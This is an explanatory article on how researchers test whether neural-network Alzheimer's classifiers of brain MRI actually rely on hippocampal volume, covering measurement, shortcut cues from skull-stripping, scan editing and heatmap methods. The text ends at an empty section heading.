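# Testing whether a neural network uses a medical feature such as hippocampal volume

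## Hippocampal volume, Alzheimer's disease and classifiers of brain scans

Alzheimer's disease is the most common form of dementia, and one of its best-documented physical signs is atrophy (shrinkage) of the hippocampus, a small part of the brain on which memory depends. The shrinkage is visible on an ordinary magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. Researchers have trained computer programs, lately neural networks, to distinguish patients' scans from those of healthy people, and the programs do it fairly well. A network that succeeds at this may not be using hippocampal volume, because the two groups' scans differ in many other ways and a network can learn to rely on any of them. The most direct way to test whether a given network uses hippocampal volume is to change the volume in a scan, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the network's output changes.

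### Measuring a hippocampus

Each person has two hippocampi, one on the inner side of each temporal lobe. Pusparani, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of deep learning models for segmentation of hippocampus volumes from MRI*, link the left hippocampus mainly with memory for events and the right one with navigation. In a healthy person in their seventies, each hippocampus has a volume of roughly 3 cubic centimetres.

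The usual scan for measuring hippocampal volume is T1-weighted MRI, which makes white matter (the brain's wiring) bright, grey matter darker and fluid nearly black. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, each with one brightness value. A healthy hippocampus fills about 2,600 voxels of 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.2 mm, a common size in Alzheimer's research.

Vijayakumar and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Comparison of Hippocampal Volume in Dementia Subtypes*, describe how a radiologist finds the hippocampus on coronal slices, which run parallel to the face. From front to back, the hippocampus first appears as a notch in the wall of a fluid-filled cavity called the temporal horn. A thin white line along its top usually separates it from the fluid. When the hippocampus has shrunk, dark fluid surrounds most of it. So a smaller hippocampus always appears with more fluid around it, which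 will matter when people edit scans.

To measure hippocampal volume by hand, a radiologist traces the outline of the hippocampus on every slice of the scan, adds up the areas and multiplies by the distance between slices. Hand tracing is the accepted standard, but it is slow, and two experts may draw different boundaries, so most large studies use software. FreeSurfer, probably the best-known program, deforms a labelled reference brain until it fits the scan, then transfers the labels to the scan. This takes about four hours per person. Newer tools are neural networks trained on existing outlines; one of them, Hippodeep, takes seven seconds.

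These timings come from Sghirripa, Bhalerao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Traditional, Deep Learning and Subfield Methods for Automatically Segmenting the Hippocampus*, an independent comparison of ten programs against hand tracing. On one set of scans, of 44 Alzheimer's patients and 42 healthy older people, the average volumes came out like this (the percentages are worked out from the averages):

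| Method | Patients (mm³) | Healthy (mm³) | Patients smaller by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tracing | 2,417 | 3,165 | 24% |
| FreeSurfer, left side | 3,019 | 3,734 | 19% |
| Hippodeep, left side | 2,096 | 2,922 | 28% |
| HSF, left side | 4,021 | 4,384 | 8% |

HSF, a program that outlines the hippocampus's internal subregions, did badly here. Volumes from FreeSurfer and Hippodeep correlated well with hand-traced volumes, at 0.81 to 0.92 depending on the side and the group. But their absolute volumes differ, and FreeSurfer overestimates more in patients than in healthy people, which narrows the measured gap between the groups. The differences were larger on scans from an Oxford memory clinic, where FreeSurfer's average for the dementia patients was about 50% larger than the hand-traced average of 2,012 mm³, though a different tracing protocol may explain part of that. *Qualitative and Quantitative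 Comparison of Hippocampal Volumetric Software Applications* also cites a large multicentre study in which two releases of FreeSurfer gave significantly different volumes.

"Hippocampal volume" therefore always means the volume as measured by a particular procedure. Some researchers also divide it by a measure of head size, since people with large heads tend to have large hippocampi. Anyone testing whether a network uses the volume has to choose one of these versions first.

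### How much smaller, and in whom

*Hippocampal volume and asymmetry in mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease* (2009), a meta-analysis of MRI studies, provides the standard estimate of how much smaller the hippocampus is in people with these conditions. In Alzheimer's disease, the left hippocampus was on average 24.2% smaller than in ageing controls, and the right was 23.1% smaller. In mild cognitive impairment, a decline too slight to count as dementia, the left was 12.9% smaller and the right 11.1%.

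In the same meta-analysis, the difference in hippocampal volume between people with Alzheimer's and controls has an effect size of 1.60 on the left and 1.52 on the right. An effect size is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. An effect size of 1.6 is large for a biological measurement, but the two groups still overlap a lot. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best single cutoff lies halfway between the averages and classifies about 79% of people correctly. Actual results are close to that or lower. *Explainable Anatomical Shape Analysis through Deep Hierarchical Generative Models* (2019) cites 78% accuracy for classification from the left and right hippocampal volumes. In *Diagnostic Value of Serum Apolipoprotein B100 Combined With Hippocampal Volume*, total volume identified only 62.7% of the patients and correctly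 ruled out 78.0% of the controls.

The raw ranges also overlap. In the hand-traced scans of Sghirripa and colleagues, patients' volumes ranged from 1,054 to 3,953 mm³ and healthy people's from 2,007 to 5,140 mm³, so a volume of 3,000 mm³ could belong to either group. One common rule, used in *Norms for Automatic Estimation of Hippocampal Atrophy*, counts a volume as abnormal if it is below the 5th percentile of healthy people. Under the bell-curve assumption, this rule would miss about half of the patients.

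A single scan can't show whether a small hippocampus has shrunk or was always small (Frankó and Joly, 2013, *Evaluating Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Rate of Regional Hippocampal Atrophy*). Measuring the loss directly takes repeated scans of the same person. *A meta-analysis of hippocampal atrophy rates in Alzheimer's disease* (Barnes, Bartlett and colleagues, 2009) pooled nine such studies, with 595 patients and 212 controls. Patients lost 4.66% of hippocampal volume a year (95% confidence interval 3.92 to 5.40) and controls lost 1.41% (0.52 to 2.30).

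At the control rate of 1.41% a year, a healthy person loses about 13% of hippocampal volume in a decade, roughly the average deficit in mild cognitive impairment. *Patterns of progressive atrophy vary with age in Alzheimer's disease patients* found that the rate in controls was about 50% higher for each extra decade of age, while in patients it was somewhat lower in the older ones. Volume is thus partly a measure of age, and a network that responds to other signs of age will tend to agree with one that responds to volume.

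A small hippocampus is not specific to Alzheimer's disease. The review *Novel insights into brain lipid metabolism in Alzheimer's disease* lists vascular dementia, semantic dementia, Parkinson's disease dementia and frontotemporal degeneration as other conditions with hippocampal atrophy. Epilepsy that starts in the temporal lobe can also shrink the hippocampus. *Identifying Morphological Patterns of Hippocampal Atrophy in Patients* reports a loss of 28% on one side in such epilepsy, compared with 33% on both sides in Alzheimer's disease. Among people who already have some form of dementia, volume may hardly help to identify Alzheimer's disease. *Differential Atrophy in the Hippocampal Subfield Volumes in Four Types* compared patients with typical Alzheimer's disease with the study's other groups pooled together. If one patient were picked at random from each side of this comparison, their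 left hippocampal volumes would be in the expected order only about 54% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

### Training a classifier and scoring it

Earlier programs started from measurements like these. Sarica, Cerasa and Quattrone (2017), in *Random Forest Algorithm for the Classification of Neuroimaging Data in Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed twelve studies of random forests, a method in which many decision trees vote on the label. The average accuracy in distinguishing patients from healthy people was 88.8%, which is on the high side because the review tabulated each study's best result. In one of the studies, the program received the MRI scan as 83 regional measurements. With a program of this kind, one at least knows which quantities went in.

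A convolutional neural network takes the voxels themselves as input. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the scan and computes a weighted sum of the brightness values at each position. Later layers do the same to the results of earlier ones, so their values summarise increasingly large regions, and the last layer produces a score for each label. The weights start out random. In training, the program runs a labelled scan through the network, compares the score with the diagnosis, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The diagnosis is the only guidance in this procedure, and no step refers to the hippocampus.

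Researchers then test the network on people whose scans were not used in training. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the subjects into five groups, train five times with a different group left out each time, and average the five test results. Information from the test scans can easily leak into the choice of model. *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2020) warns that its scores for held-out scans from its training collection may be biased, because those scans were also used to choose the best version of the model.

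Two collections of scans recur in this work. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) is an American public-private partnership that began in 2003. *Integrating Semi-supervised and Supervised Learning Methods for Label Fusion* describes ADNI's aim as testing whether repeated scans, other biological markers and cognitive tests can together track mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease. ADNI's scanners come from several manufacturers and have two magnet strengths. OASIS-3, from the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies, is an open collection of scans of older adults with and without dementia.

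Scans are usually preprocessed before they go into a network. Skull-stripping removes the skull, scalp and other non-brain tissue. Registration aligns each scan with a template, a standard average brain, so that a given position corresponds to roughly the same place in everyone. The type of registration affects how well hippocampal volume is preserved. Rigid registration only turns and shifts the head, so volumes don't change; *FAst Segmentation Through SURface Fairing (FASTSURF)* describes this kind for a set of hand-traced ADNI scans. Affine registration also stretches the whole head to the template's size. Nonlinear registration bends each region towards the template's shape, and can remove much of the difference in hippocampal volume between people before the network receives the scan.

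The experiment most relevant to feature use is in *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024), which restricted the input even further. It cropped T1-weighted scans of 925 OASIS-3 subjects to the region around the two hippocampi, blanked everything that FreeSurfer did not label as hippocampus, and slightly blurred the result. A network trained on these images receives nothing from the rest of the brain, and the amount of non-black image is almost a direct measure of hippocampal volume. This makes volume very easy to find, so results on these images are only weak evidence about networks that take whole-head scans.

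That network reached a *balanced accuracy* of 0.821. To illustrate the term, suppose a network gives two patients and eight healthy people disease scores between 0 and 1. The patients get 0.9 and 0.4. One healthy person gets 0.6 and the other seven get 0.3 or less. If a score above 0.5 counts as "Alzheimer's", the network classifies one of the two patients and seven of the eight healthy people correctly.

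The network's accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. A useless program that labels everyone healthy also has an accuracy of 0.8. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on healthy subjects, distinguishes the two. The network's balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 0.875)/2, or about 0.69, while the useless program's is 0.5, which is chance for two classes.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that a random patient gets a higher disease score than a random healthy subject, with ties counting half. Of the sixteen pairs of a patient and a healthy subject, only one is in the wrong order (the patient at 0.4 and the healthy person at 0.6), so the AUC is 15/16, about 0.94. The network ranks people well, but the cutoff is badly placed. With a cutoff of 0.35, the same network would detect both patients, with one false alarm.

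The score of 0.821 is close to the roughly 79% that a single cutoff on volume should achieve, although the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. One would expect about this score from a network that used volume and little else, but also from one that used some other cue of similar quality, so no performance score can show which cue the network used.

### Generating altered scans

Testing whether a classifier uses hippocampal volume requires pairs of scans that differ only in that volume. No patient can provide such a pair, and editing voxels by hand tends to produce images unlike any real scan. Researchers therefore use generative models, which learn from many examples what the images in a dataset look like and can produce or alter such images.

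A variational autoencoder (VAE), one of the simpler kinds of generative model, consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns that code back into an image. Training makes the decoded image resemble the original. It also encourages the codes of the whole dataset to fill a compact region without large gaps, so that slightly changing a code gives another code that also decodes to a plausible image.

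This smoothness makes editing possible. Nearly all possible patterns of voxels look like static, and the realistic images form a thin set among them, called the data manifold. Editing an image voxel by voxel easily moves it off the manifold, while editing its latent code keeps it on the manifold, or at least on the model's approximation of it. The approximation is imperfect, since a VAE's images tend to be blurrier than the originals and the model can reproduce only variation that its training data contained.

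*Explainable Anatomical Shape Analysis* describes a relative of the VAE trained on three-dimensional outlines of hippocampi, with a small classifier attached to the latent code. When the researchers decoded shapes from the Alzheimer's part of the latent space, the hippocampi were smaller, slightly more so on the left. The classifier got 81 of 100 subjects right, barely more than the 78% achieved using hippocampal volume.

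### Four claims about a feature

A *feature*, in this field, is any quantity that one can compute from an image. The usual notation writes the image as *x*, the classifier as *g* and the feature as *f*, so that *f*(*x*) is, for instance, the hippocampal volume in scan *x*. People who say that a network "picks up on" hippocampal atrophy may mean any of four things:

- The volume differs between patients and healthy people.
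- One can work out the volume from the scan, or from the values that the network computes internally.
- The network's output changes when the volume changes and the rest of the image does not.
- The network's accuracy falls when the volume no longer carries any information.

Hippocampal volume can differ between patients and healthy people, and be predictable from a network's internal values, without the network using it. Suppose a network responds only to the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, which widen as the brain shrinks. People with wide ventricles tend to have small hippocampi, so hippocampal volume could be predicted from the network's internal values. But if somebody shrank the hippocampus in a scan and left the ventricles alone, the output would not change. The network therefore does not use hippocampal volume, because using a feature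 means that changing it changes the output.

A network can use hippocampal volume even if removing that feature doesn't reduce its accuracy. For example, it might give the volume a little weight among many other cues, so that restoring a patient's hippocampus to normal size lowers the disease score from 0.90 to 0.85. The output has changed, so the network uses the feature, but the label is still "Alzheimer's", and accuracy counts only labels. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* uses accuracy to test for dependence, on the principle that removing a feature a model depends on should significantly harm its performance. The accuracy of its OASIS-3 network did fall nearly to chance once every test scan had the same hippocampal volume.

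Changes in output and losses of accuracy are both part of a network's *behaviour*, meaning its outputs on chosen inputs. Anyone who can submit scans and record the outputs can test for them without seeing the network's weights or internal values, even if the network is a commercial product whose maker keeps it secret. The generative model that edits the scans is a separate network, and the tester can examine its internals as far as the editing requires.

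## Why a known sign of disease may not be what the classifier learned

Training reduces a single measure of error, the loss. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the score the network gives the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.51. If wide ventricles help predict the diagnosis, weights that respond to the ventricles lower the loss. So do weights that respond to the hippocampus, to a thin cortex, or to the noise of a scanner that happened to scan more patients than healthy people.

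A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the medical sign the classifier should use. Some researchers call reliance on such cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from people around it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) notes a well-documented example, in which networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays have exploited chest drains. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to let air or fluid out of the chest, often because they have already found a collapsed lung. A network can therefore score well on "collapsed lung" by detecting the tube, but it will tend to miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

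If a dataset contains such a cue but the network doesn't use it, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this a spurious correlation, not shortcut learning. When several cues predict the label, networks tend to learn those that are simple to fit, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). In a brain scan, a large dark cavity with a sharp edge is presumably a simpler cue than the volume of a small grey structure next to other grey matter.

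### Several cues, the same accuracy

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, widens the ventricles, thins the cortex and shrinks the brain as a whole. These changes tend to occur in the same people, so each one helps predict the others. *Homology-based Morphometry of Brain Atrophy* (2026) found a correlation of 0.61 in ADNI scans between hippocampal volume and a mathematical summary of brain shape. The same paper treats the percentage of cerebrospinal fluid, one of the simplest volume measurements from a scan, as a strong baseline for recognising Alzheimer's disease.

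A classifier can do well without any separate measurement of the hippocampus. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) fitted a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted measurements, to three volumes: the whole brain, all grey matter, and the ventricles. Its balanced accuracy was 82.0%, slightly above the roughly 79% that a cutoff on hippocampal volume should achieve, though the two figures are based on different subjects.

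A classifier's accuracy doesn't show which of these cues it uses. Suppose that hippocampal volume and ventricular volume each had an effect size of 1.6, so that a cutoff on either would classify about 79% of people correctly. If the two cutoffs made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 33% of people despite being equally accurate.

A network would gain a lot by using both the hippocampus and the ventricles if the two cues led to independent mistakes. Combining two equally good cues gives an effect size of 1.6 × √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the cues within each group. Accuracy rises from 79% to 87% if ρ is 0, but only to 81% if ρ is 0.6. If ρ is 0.9, it rises from 78.8% to 79.4%, which is too small a gain to detect in a test set of a few hundred people. The more correlated the cues are, the less the loss differs between networks that use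 the hippocampus, the ventricles, or a mixture. The random starting weights, or how easy each cue is to compute, may then determine which of these networks training produces. The test scans usually contain the same correlations as the training scans, so test accuracy doesn't show which kind of network training produced.

A classifier can also use cues unrelated to anatomy, such as traces left by the scanner. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested brain scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, each covering about 2.5 cubic centimetres, nearly the volume of a whole hippocampus. A simple classifier still identified which of six research centres a scan came from, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The preprint also cites an earlier study that pooled 35,320 scans from 17 research projects and identified the project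 correctly 71.5% of the time. Rahbar's scans came from autism research, but nothing about the method is specific to autism. In a dementia dataset, scanner traces become a usable shortcut if patients make up a larger share of the scans from some centres than from others.

### The edge of the brain

The 2022 study also trained neural networks, and these gave an early sign that preparing a scan can create cues. It used 264 scans from 128 patients and 378 scans from 290 healthy people, all from one scanner in Graz, so differences between scanners could not play a part. The researchers varied two steps, skull-stripping and registration, and trained a separate network for each combination. The balanced accuracies were:

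| Registration | Skull left in | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% |
| Linear (here rigid) | 74.3% | 79.5% |
| Nonlinear | 77.6% | 82.1% |

Skull-stripping improved the score in every row, and registration improved it in both columns. The gaps are not large compared with the variation between the five cross-validation folds, which was 3 to 5 points. All the scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had no separate test set and picked each network by its accuracy on the held-out fold.

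Tinauer and colleagues then made heatmaps, which score each part of an image by its supposed contribution to the output. When the skull was still in the scan, the highest scores lay in the scalp and skull. After skull-stripping, they lay along the outer edge of the brain. One explanation they offer is that the cortex lies there and thins in Alzheimer's disease. Another is that the stripping program might draw the boundary differently in patients' brains than in healthy ones, creating a difference that exists only in the processed images. They could not rule out this second explanation.

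Adding a training penalty for heatmap relevance outside the brain moved the relevance to deep tissue beside the ventricles, and balanced accuracy was between 80.7% and 86.2%. On nonlinearly registered scans, the penalised network reached 83.5%, compared with 82.1% for the ordinary network on skull-stripped scans and 82.0% for the three-volume formula. If the heatmaps are right, classifiers that used quite different parts of the image had accuracies within two percentage points of each other.

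### Eight versions of the same scans

Three years later, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate the possible cues, which they reported in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They took 990 scans of 159 Alzheimer's patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people from ADNI, and matched the two sets by age and sex, but not by scanning site. They put all of each person's scans in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and nonlinearly registered every scan to a template.

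They then made eight versions of each scan, four with the skull and four without. In each set of four, one was the ordinary greyscale image and the other three were black and white. Voxels brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black, which removes texture (the pattern of lighter and darker tissue) and leaves only shape. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. At the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped brain is close to a solid silhouette. They report that the ventricles start to influence the networks' classifications at the middle threshold, and that the highest also captures features of the hippocampus.

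For each version, the researchers trained a new network up to 30 times, with ten different splits of the data and three sets of starting weights. The mean accuracies, which varied by about 4 to 5 points between runs, were:

| Version | Skull left in | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
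| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The paper concludes that the networks hardly used texture and relied on "volumetric features", particularly the contours that skull-stripping introduces. The reasoning is that stripping must help the networks, because stripping the skull from greyscale scans raised accuracy by more than 10 points, and that texture can't matter much, because removing it afterwards barely lowered accuracy. The paper also cites the heatmaps as evidence. Those for the stripped scans were brightest at the boundary of the tissue, and the heatmaps for stripped greyscale scans correlated best with those for the near-silhouettes (0.58, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the versions that kept the skull).

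### Retraining as evidence

This argument has a gap, because each version of the scans had its own network. The network trained on stripped greyscale scans may have used texture, while the one trained on black-and-white scans had no texture available and learned shape instead. If shape is an equally good cue, the second network would also reach 81.6%. The result therefore shows that shape is sufficient for this accuracy, but not what the greyscale network used.

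A large fall in accuracy would have been more informative. If no network could get near 81.6% without texture, the greyscale network must have got part of its accuracy from texture. Even that inference assumes training went equally well on both versions of the scans, and the authors acknowledge tuning the architecture for stripped greyscale scans.

For scans with the skull left in, converting greyscale to black and white at the highest threshold raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.0%, even though the conversion only removes information. With roughly 1,400 training scans, accuracy evidently depends on how easily a network can find a cue as well as on whether the cue is there.

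Skull-stripping also adds little or no information about the person, because the program works out the brain's boundary from the scan itself. Instead, it makes something easier to find. That could be the new edge, which is the paper's explanation, or anything inside the brain, including the hippocampus, now that the scalp and neck have been removed. The 78.0% result is some evidence against the edge explanation, because thresholding alone produced about two thirds of the improvement without creating an artificial edge around the brain.

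The statistics support the claim about texture better than the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that performance "remained stable across preprocessing conditions". Mean accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 81.6%, which varied too much to be called stable. The researchers compared every version with the stripped greyscale one using McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers by counting the scans that only one of them gets right. After correction for the number of tests, 120 of 600 comparisons were significant. The three stripped black-and-white versions account for only 13 of these, the best version with the skull for 7, and the other three versions with the skull for 100.

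The lack of significant differences for the stripped versions is only modest evidence that texture doesn't help. Each test set held about 300 scans from about 54 people, and the correction for 600 tests makes small differences hard to detect. Texture could add a few percentage points without the difference reaching significance.

If the heatmaps can be trusted, they suggest that the stripped greyscale network and the stripped black-and-white ones used partly different cues, despite their similar accuracy. The researchers marked the most relevant areas in each map, accounting for the top 40% of relevance, and divided the area that two maps shared by the total area they covered. The overlap between the greyscale network and the black-and-white ones was only 0.24 to 0.31.

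The same caution applies to other studies that retrain on altered inputs. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (Avci, Achara and colleagues, 2026) split brain scans into an image that preserves anatomy and a code that describes contrast, meaning the brightness differences that come from scanner settings. The study trained separate networks to predict a person's sex. On OASIS-3, balanced accuracy was 0.92 from the full scan, 0.93 from anatomy alone and 0.71 from contrast alone. This is good evidence that anatomy contains most of the information about sex. But we can't divide the 0.92 into an anatomical share and a contrast share, because the two inputs share some information and a network given the full scan could use either.

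A test of the original network has to keep its weights fixed and change its input. Giving the greyscale network black-and-white scans would be inconclusive, because they would be unlike any of its training images and its accuracy might drop for that reason alone.

### What "volumetric features" covers

In the 2025 paper, "volumetric features" covers the volume and outline of the whole brain, the ventricles, the shape of the cerebellum, and the hippocampus, so the phrase alone is not evidence that the classifier uses hippocampal volume. The preprint, *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), lists both atrophy and skull-stripping features as the main contributors.

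The two hippocampi make up about half a percent of the brain. Alzheimer's disease typically shrinks them by a quarter, which would change total brain volume by little more than a tenth of a percent. A network that responded to total brain volume would be using a volumetric feature, but its output would barely change if someone edited the hippocampus.

The near-silhouettes show little of the brain's interior, and according to the paper, hippocampal features appear only at the highest threshold. Networks trained on them still reached 78.1%, about what one would expect from a cutoff on hippocampal volume. These networks must have used some other cue, most likely one that accompanies hippocampal atrophy.

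The greyscale network could still have used hippocampal volume. The experiment was not a fair test of this because all eight versions went through nonlinear registration, which weakens the difference in hippocampal volume. Some of the difference remains because, according to the paper, nonlinear registration does not fully correct for atrophy, especially in the hippocampus. A network trained on rigidly registered scans would have a larger difference to use.

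Whether the brain's outline counts as a shortcut depends on why patients' outlines differ. If their cortex has shrunk, the network is using a real sign of the disease, though not the one doctors usually emphasise. If the skull-stripping program cuts their brains differently, the network is using an artefact. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The three-volume formula from 2022 gives some support to real atrophy, since the software that measured the volumes did not use the networks' brain masks and the formula did about as well as the best ordinary network. But this shows only that the three volumes are sufficient for that performance, not that the networks used them.

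### Shortcuts in other dementia classifiers

Researchers can remove part of this uncertainty by deliberately building a shortcut into the training data. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, first confirmed that networks could tell men from women, and Black from White subjects, using skull-stripped scans, which people can't reliably do by eye. The researchers then assembled training sets from ADNI in which most of the patients were of one sex and most of the healthy subjects of the other, and reversed the pattern in the test set. The networks performed worse than those whose training and test sets had similar proportions, and the drop was larger for the Alzheimer's class. A similar experiment with race produced a smaller drop, but ADNI has so few Black subjects that the imbalance had to be milder.

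In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, the same researchers, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, made the link between sex and diagnosis more extreme. The training set had 859 scans of healthy women and 459 of men with Alzheimer's disease, but only 21 of healthy men and 8 of women with the disease. On a test set balanced for sex, the network's worst accuracy among these four groups was lower than that of a network trained on more balanced data, although the gap was smaller than in the researchers' chest X-ray experiment.

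These experiments come closer than the skull-stripping study to testing whether a network uses a cue, because the cue stops predicting the diagnosis while the network stays the same. However, the 8 scans of women with Alzheimer's disease came from just two women, so a network may do badly on such patients simply because it had almost no examples of them. The experiments also show only that networks can learn to use a person's sex as a shortcut when the data strongly favour it, not how much an ordinary Alzheimer's classifier does so when its data are much less imbalanced.

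Classifiers that work from speech seem to have a similar problem. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) discusses earlier work on detecting dementia from voice recordings, in which cues other than speech, such as recording conditions, could strongly predict the diagnosis.

In the most recent MRI study among these, *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, Nicolae and Mocanu (2026) trained a network to sort people into healthy, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease, using scans that still included the skull. The network's heatmaps highlighted the ventricles or the temporal lobes in some slices, but the skull, the eye sockets or the empty background in many others. When they cropped the scans to the inner temporal lobe, where the hippocampus is, and trained again, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 65.1%, but that is only four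 more correct answers on 63 test scans, in a single run.

A second experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence about what training favours. Nicolae and Mocanu trained the image network alongside another network that received a table of measurements, and pushed the two networks' internal summaries of each person to agree. In one run the table contained cognitive test scores, and in another the volumes of the hippocampus and other brain regions. They then tested how well the image network alone could tell mild cognitive impairment from healthy ageing. It classified 22 of 42 scans correctly after training with the test scores, which is about chance, and 31 after training with the volumes.

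The architecture and the scans were the same in both runs. The paper's explanation is that cognitive scores nearly determine the diagnosis in ADNI, so the combined system could predict the label from the table, and training did little to make the image network extract atrophy from the scan. Each setup was run only once and the confidence intervals overlap (38% to 67% and 59% to 85%), so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But the difference is what one would expect if a network learns to measure atrophy only when doing so lowers the loss.

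## What heatmaps, correlations and internal probes can show

Several conclusions about the skull-stripping experiments depended on whether the heatmaps were right. Heatmaps are popular because they need only the trained network and an unedited scan. But the common methods compute different quantities, so two correct heatmaps of the same network can look quite different.

### How heatmap methods work

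The simplest heatmap is a gradient map, which shows where the network's score is sensitive to small changes in the image. The gradient at a voxel is how fast the score changes as that voxel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. Software can compute it for every voxel at once, with the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled because the gradient can change sharply between neighbouring voxels. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradient maps from several copies of the scan, each with different random noise added. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used 20 noisy copies in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, a large comparison of heatmap methods.

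Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's score and works backwards. It divides the score among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, until it reaches the voxels. In a version that counts only positive contributions, neuron *j* receives the relevance

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*a*ⱼ*w*⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*⁺ᵢₖ) *R*ₖ

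where *a*ⱼ is the neuron's activation, *w*⁺ⱼₖ is its positive weight towards neuron *k* in the next layer, and *R*ₖ is the relevance of neuron *k*. If a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 0.6 and 0.2, the two contributing neurons get 0.75 and 0.25. Every layer has the same total, so the relevance of all the voxels adds up to the network's score. The map shows how much each voxel contributed to that score.

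Contribution and sensitivity can differ even in a formula with two inputs. Suppose the score is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. The gradient is 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so a gradient map correctly makes *a* brighter. The contributions are 0.3 and 0.9, so relevance propagation correctly makes *b* brighter.

GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a set of coarse grids, each showing where in the scan some learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that grid's values, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the scan. The map shows roughly which parts of the scan raised the label's score. If the network has halved the resolution five times, one cell of the final grid covers 32 voxels along each axis, or 32 mm in a scan with 1 mm voxels, which is much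 wider than a hippocampus.

GradCAM is nevertheless the most common method in brain imaging. Siegel and colleagues cite a review that found 23 uses of GradCAM and its close relatives and 5 of relevance propagation. A second review found 9 uses of GradCAM and its relatives, 3 of relevance propagation and 1 of SmoothGrad.

### A bright hippocampus

All these methods score parts of the image, but they don't show which property of a part, such as the volume of the hippocampus, the network uses. If the hippocampus is bright in a heatmap, the network may be responding to its volume, its shape, the brightness of its tissue in the scan, or the edge between the tissue and the surrounding fluid.

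Feng, Provenzano and Small (2022), in *A deep learning MRI approach outperforms other biomarkers of prodromal Alzheimer's disease*, trained and tested a network on 975 scans from patients with Alzheimer's dementia and 1,943 from healthy people. The network's AUC was 0.973. Their class activation map, a relative of GradCAM, was brightest in the left medial temporal lobe, near the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. The same area on the right appeared only when they lowered the display threshold.

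The researchers regarded this location as support for their model, because Alzheimer's disease begins there. They had expected that a network might detect subtle changes in tissue brightness before much tissue was lost, and they attributed the map to "alterations in voxel signal intensity" rather than to volume. But the map would look the same if the network had used volume.

Their second experiment gives some indirect evidence about the property. They applied the network to people with mild cognitive impairment, of whom 205 later developed Alzheimer's dementia and 179 remained stable for at least four years. The network separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.788, compared with 0.733 for hippocampal volume (p = 0.048). So its score probably contained some information that the measured volume did not. That information could have come from tissue brightness, the shape of the hippocampus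 or other regions. It could even have come from the volume itself, if the network measured it more accurately than the software did.

A heatmap can also mislead when the network does respond to volume. If the score depends on left hippocampal volume minus right, both hippocampi would be bright because each strongly affects the score. But shrinking both by the same amount, which is roughly what Alzheimer's disease does, would leave the score unchanged. The two sides would have opposite signs in a gradient map, but researchers often remove the signs before displaying or scoring a map, as Siegel and colleagues did.

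If a gradient map keeps its signs, one could use it to estimate how a smaller hippocampus would change the network's score. To do this, one would multiply the gradient at each voxel by the change in brightness that the shrinkage would cause there, then add up the results. But this requires knowing what the shrunken scan would look like, and with that scan one can run the network and record the new score directly. That is also more reliable, because gradients are accurate only for small changes.

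### Hippocampal relevance and measured volume

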